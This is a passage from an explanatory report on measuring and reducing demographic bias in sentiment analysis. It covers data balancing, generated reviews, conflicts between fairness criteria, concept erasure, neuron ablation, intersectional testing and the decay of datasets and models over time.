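A gender comparison was possible but very weak. The researchers list D6's developer as a man in one table and a woman in another. According to the second table, 12 of the 18 models from datasets developed by men favoured men, as did three of the six from datasets developed by women. Even if only one of those six had favoured men, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The actual evidence is even weaker, because each dataset supplied two models and the test treated them as independent.

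The 2024 audit included only seven tools with known developers. Both tools by Hindu developers favoured Hindus. Of the five tools by Muslim developers, two favoured Muslims, one favoured Hindus and two favoured neither. If the developers' religion had no influence, both of the Hindu developers' tools would still be among the three that favoured Hindus about one time in seven. That probability is too high for the result to establish a link, but the result doesn't rule one out.

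In *Biased Programmers?*, a much larger experiment on a different task, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. They randomly gave some engineers training data with realistic gaps in who it covered, and others data without those gaps. They compared the predictions with real test results for 20,000 people and checked whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

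Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort when they had it. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. The evidence is stronger for gender than for race, because 29% of the engineers were women but only about 5%, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino.

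The experiment leaves out the main way a developer's background could affect a sentiment dataset, which is through the choice of where to look for data. Cowgill and colleagues gave their engineers the data. Someone building a Bengali dataset has to choose websites and search words, and a team that knows only *pani* may never search for *jol*. A mixed team would probably notice more omissions of this kind, but neither the Bengali audits nor this experiment tested that.

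Cowgill and colleagues did find a benefit from mixed teams. Two men's prediction errors tended to be similar, so averaging their predictions removed less error than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two people's errors vary equally and average out to zero, then

variance of the averaged error = v × (1 + r) ÷ 2

where v is the variance of one person's errors and r is the correlation between the two people's errors. In an invented example, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 90% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.4 leaves 70%. This makes predictions more accurate, but it doesn't remove a bias that both people share. If both programs underrate women by two points, so will their average.

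### Equal numbers and equal labels

A model can learn to associate a group with a sentiment even when its training data has equal numbers of texts from each group. Suppose a dataset has 500 tweets in each of two dialects, and 500 positive and 500 negative tweets overall. If 400 of the positive tweets are in the first dialect and only 100 are in the second, a model could ignore what the tweets mean, label everything in the first dialect positive and everything in the second negative, and be right 80% of the time.

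To prevent this, a builder can balance the groups within each label, either by discarding texts or by giving each text a weight:

weight = texts with the label ÷ (number of groups × texts with the label in this group)

The 400 positive tweets in the first dialect each get a weight of 500 ÷ (2 × 400) = 0.625, and the 100 in the second dialect each get 500 ÷ (2 × 100) = 2.5. Each dialect then contributes the equivalent of 250 positive tweets. Once the negative tweets are weighted the same way, the dialect-only rule is right half the time. Discarding tweets to reach the same balance would leave only 400 of the 1,000.

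In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested this method on tweets in African American or standard American English. The sentiment labels came from emoji, which the dataset's builders had removed from the tweets. The dataset already had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets. A classifier trained on it still had a gap of 31.0 percentage points between the dialects in the share of tweets it labelled correctly, combining the gaps for positive and negative tweets. Balancing the dialects within each sentiment reduced the gap to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%.

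They also trained a system to identify people's professions from online biographies, with these results:

| Balancing | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Equal totals for men and women | 82.3% | 15.6 points |
| Men and women balanced within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| Every combination of gender and profession equal | 74.7% | 7.4 points |

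Equal totals produced an improvement of only 0.4 points, which is about the size of the random variation between training runs. Balancing within professions removed more than a third of the gap but lowered accuracy by almost three points. The strictest method reduced the gap further but lowered accuracy much more, perhaps because it gave rare professions as much weight as common ones.

*The Authors Matter* (2021) also supports the distinction between equal totals and equal labels. In one experiment, the training sets were balanced overall but had a different mix of positive and negative examples for each group of authors, and the resulting predictions depended on the authors' demographics. Balancing labels across a whole dataset, as Levy and colleagues did in five languages, is a separate step and mainly corrects scores that are too high or too low for everyone.

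Balancing within labels still left a gap of 21.5 points between the dialects, possibly because Han and colleagues trained only a classifier on top of a pretrained model. Balancing their tweets couldn't fix any weakness in how that model represented African American English. The dataset's builders assigned race labels based on the wording of the tweets, so the result applies to dialects and not to Black authors in general.

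Balancing also helped in two studies of related tasks. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), a system for detecting signs of depression performed differently for men of colour than for everyone else, and balanced training data reduced the difference but did not remove it. Balancing the groups to match either of two national estimates of depression rates gave similar results, so the exact proportions may not matter much.

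*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports that a toxic comment detector became better at separating toxic from harmless comments as its training data became more balanced. This overall improvement doesn't by itself show that the differences between groups shrank. The detector also produced fewer false alarms than Perspective API, an existing service, but the balance of their data wasn't the only difference between the two systems.

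### Generated reviews for a missing group

If a dataset has few texts by a group, its builder can generate more. Md Saiful Islam (2025), in *Mitigating Intersectional Gender and Racial Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tried this in English and Bengali. The training data had 800 reviews assigned to white men, 600 to Black men, 400 to white women and 200 to Black women, and the test data had 500 for each group. Islam used T5, a text-generating model, to produce roughly 600 more reviews for the Black women group, and used the multilingual version, mT5, for Bengali. The prompts specified the author's race and gender and whether the product review should be positive or negative.

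Islam then retrained four types of simple classifier on the enlarged data. In one English comparison, the F1 score for Black women rose from 0.80 to 0.84, which reduced the gap with white men from 0.06 to 0.02. In a Bengali comparison, it rose from 0.74 to 0.77 and the gap fell from 0.09 to 0.06. Average F1 across all groups rose from 0.81 to 0.84 in English and from 0.74 to 0.81 in Bengali.

These results look encouraging but are weak evidence that more diverse data reduces demographic bias. The reviews came without reliable information about who wrote them. Islam writes that the race and gender labels were inferred from the text, "likely" through names or wording, and describes the distribution of groups as simulated. "Black" and "white" are also poor categories for people who write Bengali reviews. The classifiers may have improved on wording that the labelling method associated with Black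 women, rather than on reviews that Black women wrote.

The experiment also lacked a control for the amount of training data. Adding 600 reviews increased the training set from 2,000 to 2,600, and more data usually improves a simple classifier. Islam could have trained another copy with 600 ordinary reviews, or with generated reviews that mentioned no race or gender. If that copy had improved just as much, the benefit would have come from the quantity of data.

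The prompts may even have introduced a new imbalance. The classifiers sorted reviews into positive, negative and neutral, but the prompts were only for positive and negative ones. If a third of the original 200 reviews for Black women were neutral, that share would fall to about 8% once the prompted reviews were added. Han and colleagues' results suggest that such a difference in labels between groups can create bias.

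The published figures are also inconsistent. A rise in F1 from 0.68 to 0.79 appears as an English result in one part of the paper and a Bengali result in another. The abstract gives an overall improvement of 9.5 percentage points, but the averages rose by three points in English and seven in Bengali. All of these figures show an improvement, so its direction is more credible than its size.

### Whether gains reach other groups and phrasings

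Islam tested the retrained classifiers on the same four groups and reported no results for any others. The study also did not include a separate test with different phrasings, such as counterfactual pairs or reviews by people who had stated their own race and gender. Han and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their tweets and biographies were real, but they too tested only the groups they had balanced, so neither study shows what happens to other groups.

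Díaz and colleagues came closest to testing new wording in an experiment that reduced age bias by removing tweets from the training data. But their new test sentences still used "old" and "young", so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would treat "pensioner" and "teenager" alike.

There are good reasons to doubt that gains will spread automatically. Das and colleagues' 2024 audit found that tools often scored text differently when it stated a nationality than when its vocabulary implied one, so adding texts that contain the word "Indian" may not improve how tools score texts that contain *jol*. Their 2025 audit found models that had a clear bias on one attribute but no consistent bias on the other two. Adding text about some groups could also make others worse off by comparison if the added text is unusually positive.

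A builder could check this by adding Bengali texts about Hindus and Muslims to one copy of a dataset and the same number of unrelated texts to another, then fine-tuning the same base model several times on each copy. The builder would compare the score gaps between Hindus and Muslims, first for phrases in the added texts and then for surnames and family terms that those texts didn't contain. Testing sentences about Buddhists and Christians would show whether the additions had helped or harmed groups they didn't cover.

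### Which kinds of diversity have evidence behind them

Balancing groups within each label has the best support, because Han and colleagues changed only the balance and measured a smaller gap. Their experiments used English text and two groups at a time, so the size of the benefit in other languages is unknown. There is almost no support for equalizing group totals alone. Generated text is promising mainly where real text is scarce, but it needs a controlled test with reliable information about authors.

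The case for including more authors and sources is partly common sense, since a model can't learn expressions it never encounters. This is a good reason to expect better accuracy, but a weaker reason to expect equal accuracy across groups. In Thelwall's study of hotel reviews, the system did worse on men's reviews even when it was trained only on reviews by men. The evidence is least favourable for adding languages, because multilingual training often increased bias in the experiments described earlier.

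Ding and colleagues showed that different annotators produce different labels, but that doesn't establish that a more varied group of annotators leads to a less biased model. The belief that diverse developers build less biased datasets is also still an assumption. There are other good reasons to involve them, including fairness in who gets the work and knowledge of how people write.

The most useful first step before collecting another 1,000 Bengali texts is to count the existing ones by each combination of demographic group and sentiment label. If most texts with Indian Bengali vocabulary are complaints, collecting 1,000 more from the same complaints page would make the dataset larger and, by most measures, more diverse, but probably also more biased. It would be better to collect positive texts in that vocabulary.

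## Why bias cannot be reduced to zero on every measure

Better data and training can reduce bias, but some common measures of bias conflict, so improving one can make another worse. In practice, models can also infer a writer's group from many clues, and nobody has enough text to test every combination of groups.

### When fairness criteria conflict

Suppose a system reads hotel reviews by two groups of guests. Group A's reviews are 70% positive and group B's are 40% positive, perhaps because many guests in group B use wheelchairs and the hotels have no lifts. For both groups, the system recognises 90% of positive reviews (the true positive rate) and mistakes 10% of negative reviews for positive ones (the false positive rate). With 100 reviews from each group, the results are:

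| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 70 | 40 |
| Positive classification rate | 66% | 42% |
| Positive labels that are correct (precision) | 95% (63 of 66) | 86% (36 of 42) |
| Negative labels that are correct | 79% (27 of 34) | 93% (54 of 58) |

The two groups have equal error rates, but their labels are not equally reliable. Among reviews labelled positive, 14% of group B's are really complaints, compared with 5% of group A's. Negative labels are less reliable for group A. If a moderation tool with these error rates deleted everything it labelled negative, a fifth of its deletions from group A would be mistakes.

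Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the same conflict in COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white defendants did. For any such system,

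false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

where p is the share of the group's cases that are truly positive. If p differs between two groups, a system that makes any false positives can't have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate for both. To raise group B's precision to 95% while still recognising 90% of its positive reviews, the hotel system would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 10% to about 3.2%.

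Equal positive classification rates would be even harder to justify here. To label 66% of group B's reviews positive, the system would have to mislabel at least 26 of its 60 complaints. A perfectly accurate system would fail this criterion because its rates would be 70% and 40%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. One of their conditions is calibration, which means, for example, that 80% of the reviews that score 0.8 in each group should be positive. The average score of positive reviews must also be the same in both groups, as must the average score of negative reviews.

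A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of positive reviews. If positive reviews average y and negative reviews average x in both groups, then

0.7 = 0.7y + 0.3x for group A

0.4 = 0.4y + 0.6x for group B

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the system never makes a mistake.

The conflict therefore disappears if prediction is perfect or if the groups have equal shares of positive reviews. With equal shares, a system can meet all three conditions by giving every review the same score, so a system that meets them isn't necessarily useful. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal. The conflict is small when the shares differ little. For example, if 52% of one group's reviews and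 48% of the other's were positive, the error rates above would give precision of 90.7% and 89.3%.

Auditors can unintentionally remove the conflict from a test. In Wong's comparison of French and English, half the reviews in each language were positive. On a test like that, the hotel system would have 90% precision for both groups, and the difference would appear only on ordinary reviews.

### Why a zero score gap is still possible

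A zero score gap on counterfactual pairs is still possible. Both sentences in a pair express the same sentiment, so the two groups in the test have equal shares of positive sentences, which is one of the exceptions to the theorem. A developer could guarantee a zero gap by replacing every name, pronoun and identity term with the same placeholder before scoring, because the two sentences would then be identical and would have to get the same score.

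Masking would guarantee a zero gap only for the words on the developer's list. A Bengali system that masked "Hindu" and "Muslim" could still score sentences differently depending on whether they used *jol* or *pani*, and a Spanish system that masked *ella* could still be influenced by the feminine ending of *enfadada*. A zero gap also doesn't show how accurately the system classifies text written by different groups, such as complaints in a particular dialect.

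### Group information that survives removal

Even without identity terms, a text contains clues to its writer's group in the names of friends, the subjects it covers, and its spelling and grammar. Researchers have found it hard to remove all of this information from inside a model.

Some early work was on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses are close together. Debiasing methods found the direction that separates "he" from "she" and removed it from words such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two of these methods. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. With the older method, the clusters still matched the original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier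 trained on another 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 more with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. The associations could still be recovered because "nurse", though no longer closer to "she" than to "he", was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Those embeddings are now mainly of historical interest, because they give a word the same representation in every sentence. Language models compute a new representation for each context, but these representations also contain information about groups. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports that classifiers could predict gender from models' representations of users' self-descriptions with 66% to 75% accuracy, before any attempt to remove that information. How much better this is than guessing depends on the proportion of men among the users. Gender was no easier to predict from the representations of the newer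 Llama 3.1 and Mistral models than from those of BERT.

Many methods for removing an attribute from a representation protect only against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that a more flexible classifier can readily recover the attribute afterwards. A developer who checked only with a linear classifier would wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone.

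A model's representation of a review can reveal the writer's gender even if the model ignores gender when predicting sentiment. Experiments that recover gender from the representation show that a system could treat groups differently, but an auditor still has to test the scores to find out whether it does.

Removing all information about a writer's group can also make labels less accurate. If a representation contains no such information, any label computed from it must be positive equally often for both groups. With equal numbers of reviews from groups A and B, at least 15% of the labels would then be wrong. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no method can keep all the useful information and remove all information about the attribute if the two are entangled.

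### Changing the model or its training

In adversarial training, developers train a sentiment system alongside a second network, the adversary, which is trained to identify the writer's group from the system's internal representation. They adjust the system to predict sentiment well while making the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on tweets in African American and standard American English, using emoji as sentiment labels. They used a balanced dataset, in which each sentiment had equal numbers of tweets in both dialects, and an unbalanced one, in which the mix of dialects differed between positive and negative tweets.

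| Training | Sentiment accuracy, balanced | Dialect recovered, balanced | Sentiment accuracy, unbalanced | Dialect recovered, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

The method worked, but less well than it first seemed. During training, the single adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. But when Elazar and Goldberg trained a new network of the same design on the finished representations of the same tweets, it recovered the dialect 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, recovery rose to 59.7%.

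The tweets that the new networks consistently identified show which demographic cues remained. "Going over Bae house" revealed the dialect through its grammar, and "I want to be tan again" revealed it through its subject. These tweets also tended to contain rarer words, which the adversary had probably seen too few times to learn.

The loss of accuracy in the unbalanced data is hard to judge. Dialect was a useful clue to sentiment there, so a system that stopped using it would score lower even if it used the rest of each tweet just as well. Dialect was not a clue in the balanced data, so the drop of 2.7 points with one adversary is a better estimate of how much the adversary harms sentiment detection itself.

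Newer methods come closer to full removal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, after erasure, even flexible classifiers recover gender from word embeddings only at near-random levels. Simai and colleagues train an encoder to compress a language model's representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original from it. The decoder also receives the person's group, so the encoder doesn't need to store it, and the training penalises any remaining statistical link between the compressed version and the group.

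One test of the method used online biographies, where the task was to identify a person's profession. With BERT, profession accuracy was about 74%, and classifiers recovered gender about 56% of the time, close to chance for this dataset. The best previous method reached about 61% profession accuracy at the same level of gender recovery. With a Llama model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender recovery was about 63%. On dialect tweets, the method also preserved more sentiment accuracy than the main alternative when little dialect information remained.

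These results weaken Gonen and Goldberg's conclusion that debiasing mostly hides bias, at least for one known attribute at a time. Simai and colleagues' mathematical guarantee is narrower than the results might suggest because it assumes perfect reconstruction and complete independence from the attribute. They state that removal "is not a fairness guarantee".

*Model and Evaluation* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) proposes training multilingual classifiers to represent texts similarly when they have the same label but different groups. Another part of the training does the same for texts in different languages. Because the method aligns groups only within a label, it doesn't push the classifier towards equal rates of positive classification. It is therefore a better fit for groups whose texts differ in sentiment, but even if it equalised error rates, precision would still differ between those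 groups.

Counterfactual training reduces bias by changing the training data. For a review that begins "My dad loved this hotel", a developer adds a copy that begins "My mom" and has the same label, so that neither phrase predicts sentiment. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) cites research in which this approach preserved a language model's performance much better than debiasing its word embeddings.

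Counterfactual swaps may matter less than they appear to. In machine translation, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on counterfactual sentences improved results, but fine-tuning on equivalent sentences without the swaps improved them similarly, so much of the benefit could have come from the extra training.

*Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) treats gender as a domain, a term that usually means a type of text such as legal or medical writing. Developers routinely adapt a system to a new domain by fine-tuning it on a small, suitable sample, which takes less work than rebuilding all its training data. The paper describes doing this with gender-balanced text, mixed with ordinary text so that the system doesn't lose what it already learned. A developer could do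 the same for sentiment with reviews balanced by gender and label.

The translation experiments also produced a misleading score. The original English–Spanish system scored surprisingly low for stereotyping, but it translated people as male more than six times as often as female, so it had little opportunity to distinguish between stereotypically male and female jobs.

Researchers can also intervene in a trained model. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the neurons, or small computing units, that contributed most to stereotyped answers. They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in steps and measured how much more likely the stereotyped answer became. They then switched off the most influential neurons and tested the models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino:

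| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama's bias fell by 85%, but part of that may be a side effect of making the model worse. The bias test asks questions about two people without giving enough information to answer them, so the correct response is "unknown". The score is

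bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share leaves out "unknown" answers. A model that picked one of the two people at random would choose the stereotyped answer half the time and score 0, the same as a model that always answered "unknown". Llama's ten-point loss on the knowledge test makes this a real possibility, and publishing the share of "unknown" answers would help settle it. Olmo's result is more modest but easier to accept, since its bias fell by 26% with little loss of knowledge.

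### Debiasing across languages

In *Mind the Gap*, Hira, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested large language models in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and found that debiasing methods trained in English did not transfer reliably to the other languages. One of these methods, preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some answers over others, also created trade-offs between languages.

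Gamboa and colleagues' results suggest a reason. They identified the 500 neurons most involved in bias in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap ranged from 7%, for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo, to 31%, for English and Chinese in Llama. Switching off the English neurons would therefore leave most of the Filipino ones active. Overlap between attributes, such as age and disability, ranged from 11% to 81%. Both studies used question answering, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in sentiment analysis, but a developer can't assume that a fix made in English also works in Turkish.

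Multilingual models are also an unreliable remedy. Levy and colleagues mention that Ahn and Oh tried to reduce ethnic bias in six languages by using multilingual models to correct monolingual ones. This could backfire in sentiment analysis, since Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez found that multilingual pretraining greatly increased racial bias in German.

### Too many combinations to test

Câmara and colleagues note that most debiasing methods target one attribute at a time. This can leave bias that affects specific combinations of attributes. Suppose a system gives average scores of 0.6 to white men, 0.5 to white women, 0.5 to Black men and 0.6 to Black women. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average 0.55, and so do Black and white people. Separate tests for race and gender would find no difference, although white women and Black men both score 0.1 lower than the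 other two groups.

Testing every combination of demographic attributes quickly becomes impractical. Levy and colleagues' categories give 2 genders × 5 races × 6 religions × 17 nationalities = 1,020 combinations in each language. They combined gender with only one other attribute at a time, which gives 56 combinations.

To compare a system's accuracy for two groups of writers, an auditor needs enough labelled texts from each. Suppose accuracy is near 50%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number required is

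texts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 1,020 combinations, that makes about 1.6 million texts per language, eight times the number of training reviews per language in the Amazon corpus. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the total.

Collecting the texts would be harder than the total suggests because some combinations are rare. If one writer in 1,000 belongs to a combination, an auditor sampling at random would need about 1.6 million texts to find 1,570 by that group. If the auditor then compared each combination with everyone else at the 5% significance level, about 51 would appear to differ by chance, even if the system treated them all equally.

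Not every combination matters equally, and some, such as Swedish Hispanic Hindus, hardly exist. An auditor can also estimate a separate effect for each attribute and assume that the effects add up, which takes only 27 numbers: a baseline, one for gender, four for race, five for religion and 16 for nationality. But an audit that makes this assumption cannot detect intersectional bias. A sensible compromise is to choose a few combinations where there is reason to expect harm and collect enough text to test them properly.

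Counterfactual pairs need far less data, because a program can insert all 1,020 combinations of gender, race, religion and nationality into 27 templates to produce 27,540 sentences. However, those sentences wouldn't test a sentiment model's accuracy on people's own writing, and few people would mention all four attributes in one phrase.

### What a passed test can show

A test can find only the biases it looks for, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a good result on their test may create "a false sense of security". In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, for example, the system passed its test because the adversary could only guess at demographic information, but a new network of the same design as the adversary then recovered that information.

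Passing a bias test doesn't rule out rare failures, even of the kind being tested. If changing a name altered the label of 1% of a platform's posts, a random sample of 300 posts would contain no such case about 5% of the time. On a platform with a million posts a day, that 1% would be 10,000 posts. Template sentences are not a random sample of real posts, so passing on 300 of them is weaker evidence than passing on 300 randomly sampled posts.

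An auditor can make a narrower claim by choosing the largest acceptable gap before the test. If the limit is 0.02 and the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the auditor can conclude that the average gap on sentences of this kind is acceptably small. An interval that extends past the limit would not support that claim, even if the test found no significant bias.

### When identity should affect a score

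A zero gap is not always the right goal, because people disagree about when a person's identity should affect a score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that the meaning of "no bias" differs by application. Elazar and Goldberg define a fair classifier as one that doesn't take the protected attribute into account. That rule is reasonable for credit ratings, one of their examples, but less obviously right for interpreting language.

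Some words are affectionate between members of a group but insulting from outsiders. A system that used the speaker's identity could label both uses correctly, but its score would change with that identity, and a counterfactual test would count the change as bias. A system that did not use identity would pass the test but mislabel one of the two uses whenever the rest of the text didn't show which was meant.

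Using writers' identities could make the labels more accurate for them. But it would require the system to collect or guess sensitive information, and a wrong guess could make the label worse. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so an auditor can't decide by calculation whether the system should use identity.

The system's purpose helps narrow the choice of measure. A company comparing satisfaction across groups wants to detect real differences in opinion, so equal error rates probably matter more than equal positive classification rates. Someone who acts on individual labels needs them to be equally reliable for each group, so equal precision matters more. A moderation team has to decide whether it is worse to remove harmless posts or to miss abusive ones, and the people who write the posts should arguably have a say.

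### Reducing a specified gap

Despite the obstacles to removing all bias, developers can still reduce large gaps that they have specified in advance. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* presents a method for reducing differences in sentiment within a chosen set of country names, occupations or personal names.

There is fairly good evidence that developers can reduce bias on a single measure. Díaz and colleagues almost eliminated the gap between "old" and "young" by removing the training tweets that contained either word. With a single adversary, Elazar and Goldberg removed more than half of the dialect information recoverable above chance in the balanced data, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Both results are consistent with the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which rules out meeting several criteria at once but still allows large improvements on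 one of them.

A developer should name the groups, language, measure and acceptable gap before starting, then report accuracy and the other fairness measures before and after the change, so that others can check the result. The final test should use new phrasings. If the aim was to remove information, it should also use a newly trained classifier on unseen texts, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend. Raising Google's score for "I'm homosexual" from −0.4 to 0 would have been worthwhile even without proof that the system scored every other sentence about gay people fairly.

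## Repeating an audit as data, models and language change

A bias audit describes how one version of a system treated one collection of text. Developers replace their systems and people change how they write, so an old result may reveal little about the system a company uses today. Auditors often can't repeat an audit exactly, because platforms have deleted some of the posts or developers have replaced the system. If they repeat it with new text, a different result could come from a change in the system or from the text itself.

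### Datasets that disappear

Both audits led by Goldfarb-Tarrant trained models on the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus, built by Keung and colleagues. Amazon has since marked the corpus as deprecated and no longer hosts it. According to the *Dataset Card for The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share datasets and models, it is "no longer accessible" because the data providers withdrew it. The larger collection of American reviews used in the study of cross-lingual transfer is also unavailable, according to Hugging Face's *Defunct dataset*.

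At least one copy of the multilingual corpus survives as *AmazonReviewsClassification*, part of the MTEB benchmark for text representations. It has training, validation and test reviews in languages including Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The original licence forbade republishing the reviews, so a research team would have to find out whether it may use the copy. Even a complete copy would contain no reviews written after 1 November 2019.

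The licence also barred users from identifying reviewers or linking reviews to personal information, so auditors could not look up reviewers' profiles to compare accuracy for men and women.

Trained models can remain available after their training data is gone. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released 1,525 models from the transfer study, including versions saved partway through training, along with their evaluation code. An auditor with those files could test the old models on new sentences, but couldn't retrain them without the training reviews.

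Twitter datasets tend to shrink gradually. The platform's rules generally allowed researchers to publish only tweet IDs, so anyone reusing a large dataset had to download the tweets again and could not recover those deleted since. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, did this for 30 datasets about events such as elections and earthquakes. Of 147 million tweets collected between 2012 and 2016, 81.4% were still available in May 2016, and their wording was largely representative of the original datasets.

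Tweet datasets on controversial subjects lose much more of their content. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, checked 16 datasets from political science papers in May 2023. On average, 78% of the tweets remained in datasets on ordinary subjects, but only 36% remained in datasets on sensitive subjects such as violence or racism. In a dataset of violent political tweets from around the 2020 US election, only 16% remained, and Twitter's account suspensions accounted for more than half of the losses.

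Uneven losses of tweets can change how a group appears in a sentiment dataset. Suppose a dataset has 500 friendly and 500 hostile tweets about a minority. If 78% of the friendly tweets and 36% of the hostile ones remain, that leaves 390 and 180, and the friendly share rises from 50% to 68%. A model trained on the remaining tweets could well score the minority higher than a model trained on the originals, even though nobody changed the labels or the method.

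An auditor can securely store the text of tweets at the time of the first audit so that later deletions don't change the dataset. However, some people delete their tweets because they no longer want anyone to read them.

### Names, words and groups that date

The words in a test can also go out of date. Naming fashions change, so a list of popular baby names from 2000 will suggest middle-aged people by 2045. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the apparent age of a name affected language models' choices. If a test keeps the same names for decades, an apparent change in the gap between ethnic groups could therefore be a response to age, though it is unclear how large this effect would be in sentiment scores.

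Identity terms can gain or lose negative meanings. "Queer" was mainly an insult for much of the twentieth century, but many people now use it to describe themselves. Words that express sentiment also change, and *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives "sick" and "fire" as examples of terms that can shift from negative to positive. If young people adopt the new meanings first, a system trained only on the old ones will misread their praise more often than other people's.

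Events can make a group more important to test. Levy and colleagues' scores for Russians predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are poor evidence of how a newer system treats Russians or Ukrainians.

### How quickly accuracy falls

*Building for Tomorrow* (2022) has some of the clearest measurements of how sentiment systems age. The researchers trained classifiers on text from a single year and tested them on text from every other year, keeping the amount of text and the mix of labels the same. They used three collections:

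| Text | Years | Source of the labels | Result on later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tweets, positive or negative | 2013–2020 | Emoji | Slight fall in accuracy |
| Amazon book reviews, one or five stars | 2000–2018 | Reviewers' ratings | Stable, sometimes better |
| Tweets for or against gender equality | 2014–2019 | Hashtags | Fall of more than 10% after five years, even with the best model |

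Performance on the book reviews probably held up because their vocabulary shrank over time, leaving fewer unfamiliar words in later years. In the tweets, by contrast, roughly 60% of the distinct words in a year's text appeared in no other year. Old sentiment systems therefore get worse at different rates, and one used on political arguments probably needs checking more often than one used on book reviews.

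The LongEval competition measured the decline on human-labelled tweets. Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, put the date in front of each tweet so that the model could use it. This entry had the smallest relative drop over the shorter of the competition's two time gaps, about two years, and still lost 6.6% of its original score.

Lower performance on a later test set doesn't prove that a model has become outdated, because the later tweets may be harder to classify. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends training a separate model on each of several periods and testing each model on all later periods. If models trained on data from 2016, 2017 and 2018 all do worse as the time between training and test data grows, one unusually difficult year is unlikely to be the cause.

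*Building for Tomorrow* also offers a cheap warning sign that requires no new labels:

familiarity = words in both the training text and the new text ÷ words only in the new text

If the new text has 10,000 different words and 8,000 of them also occur in the training text, familiarity is the 8,000 shared words divided by the 2,000 unshared ones, or 4. If only 7,000 of the next year's 10,000 words are shared, it falls to 2.3. The correlation between familiarity and performance was between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three collections, so a drop in familiarity is a reason to check performance but can't replace the check. The measure also misses old words with new meanings, such as "sick", because they appear in both texts.

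Newer models' scores also vary with the date of the test material. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on material from different years. Both did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers. For 19 open models on 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the average of all past years. None of the 12 datasets was about sentiment.

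All of these studies measured accuracy and none compared demographic groups, so they don't show whether score gaps between groups grow over time. A fall in accuracy could affect everyone equally or mainly the groups whose language changes fastest, and an overall figure wouldn't show which.

### When a prompted model replaces a trained classifier

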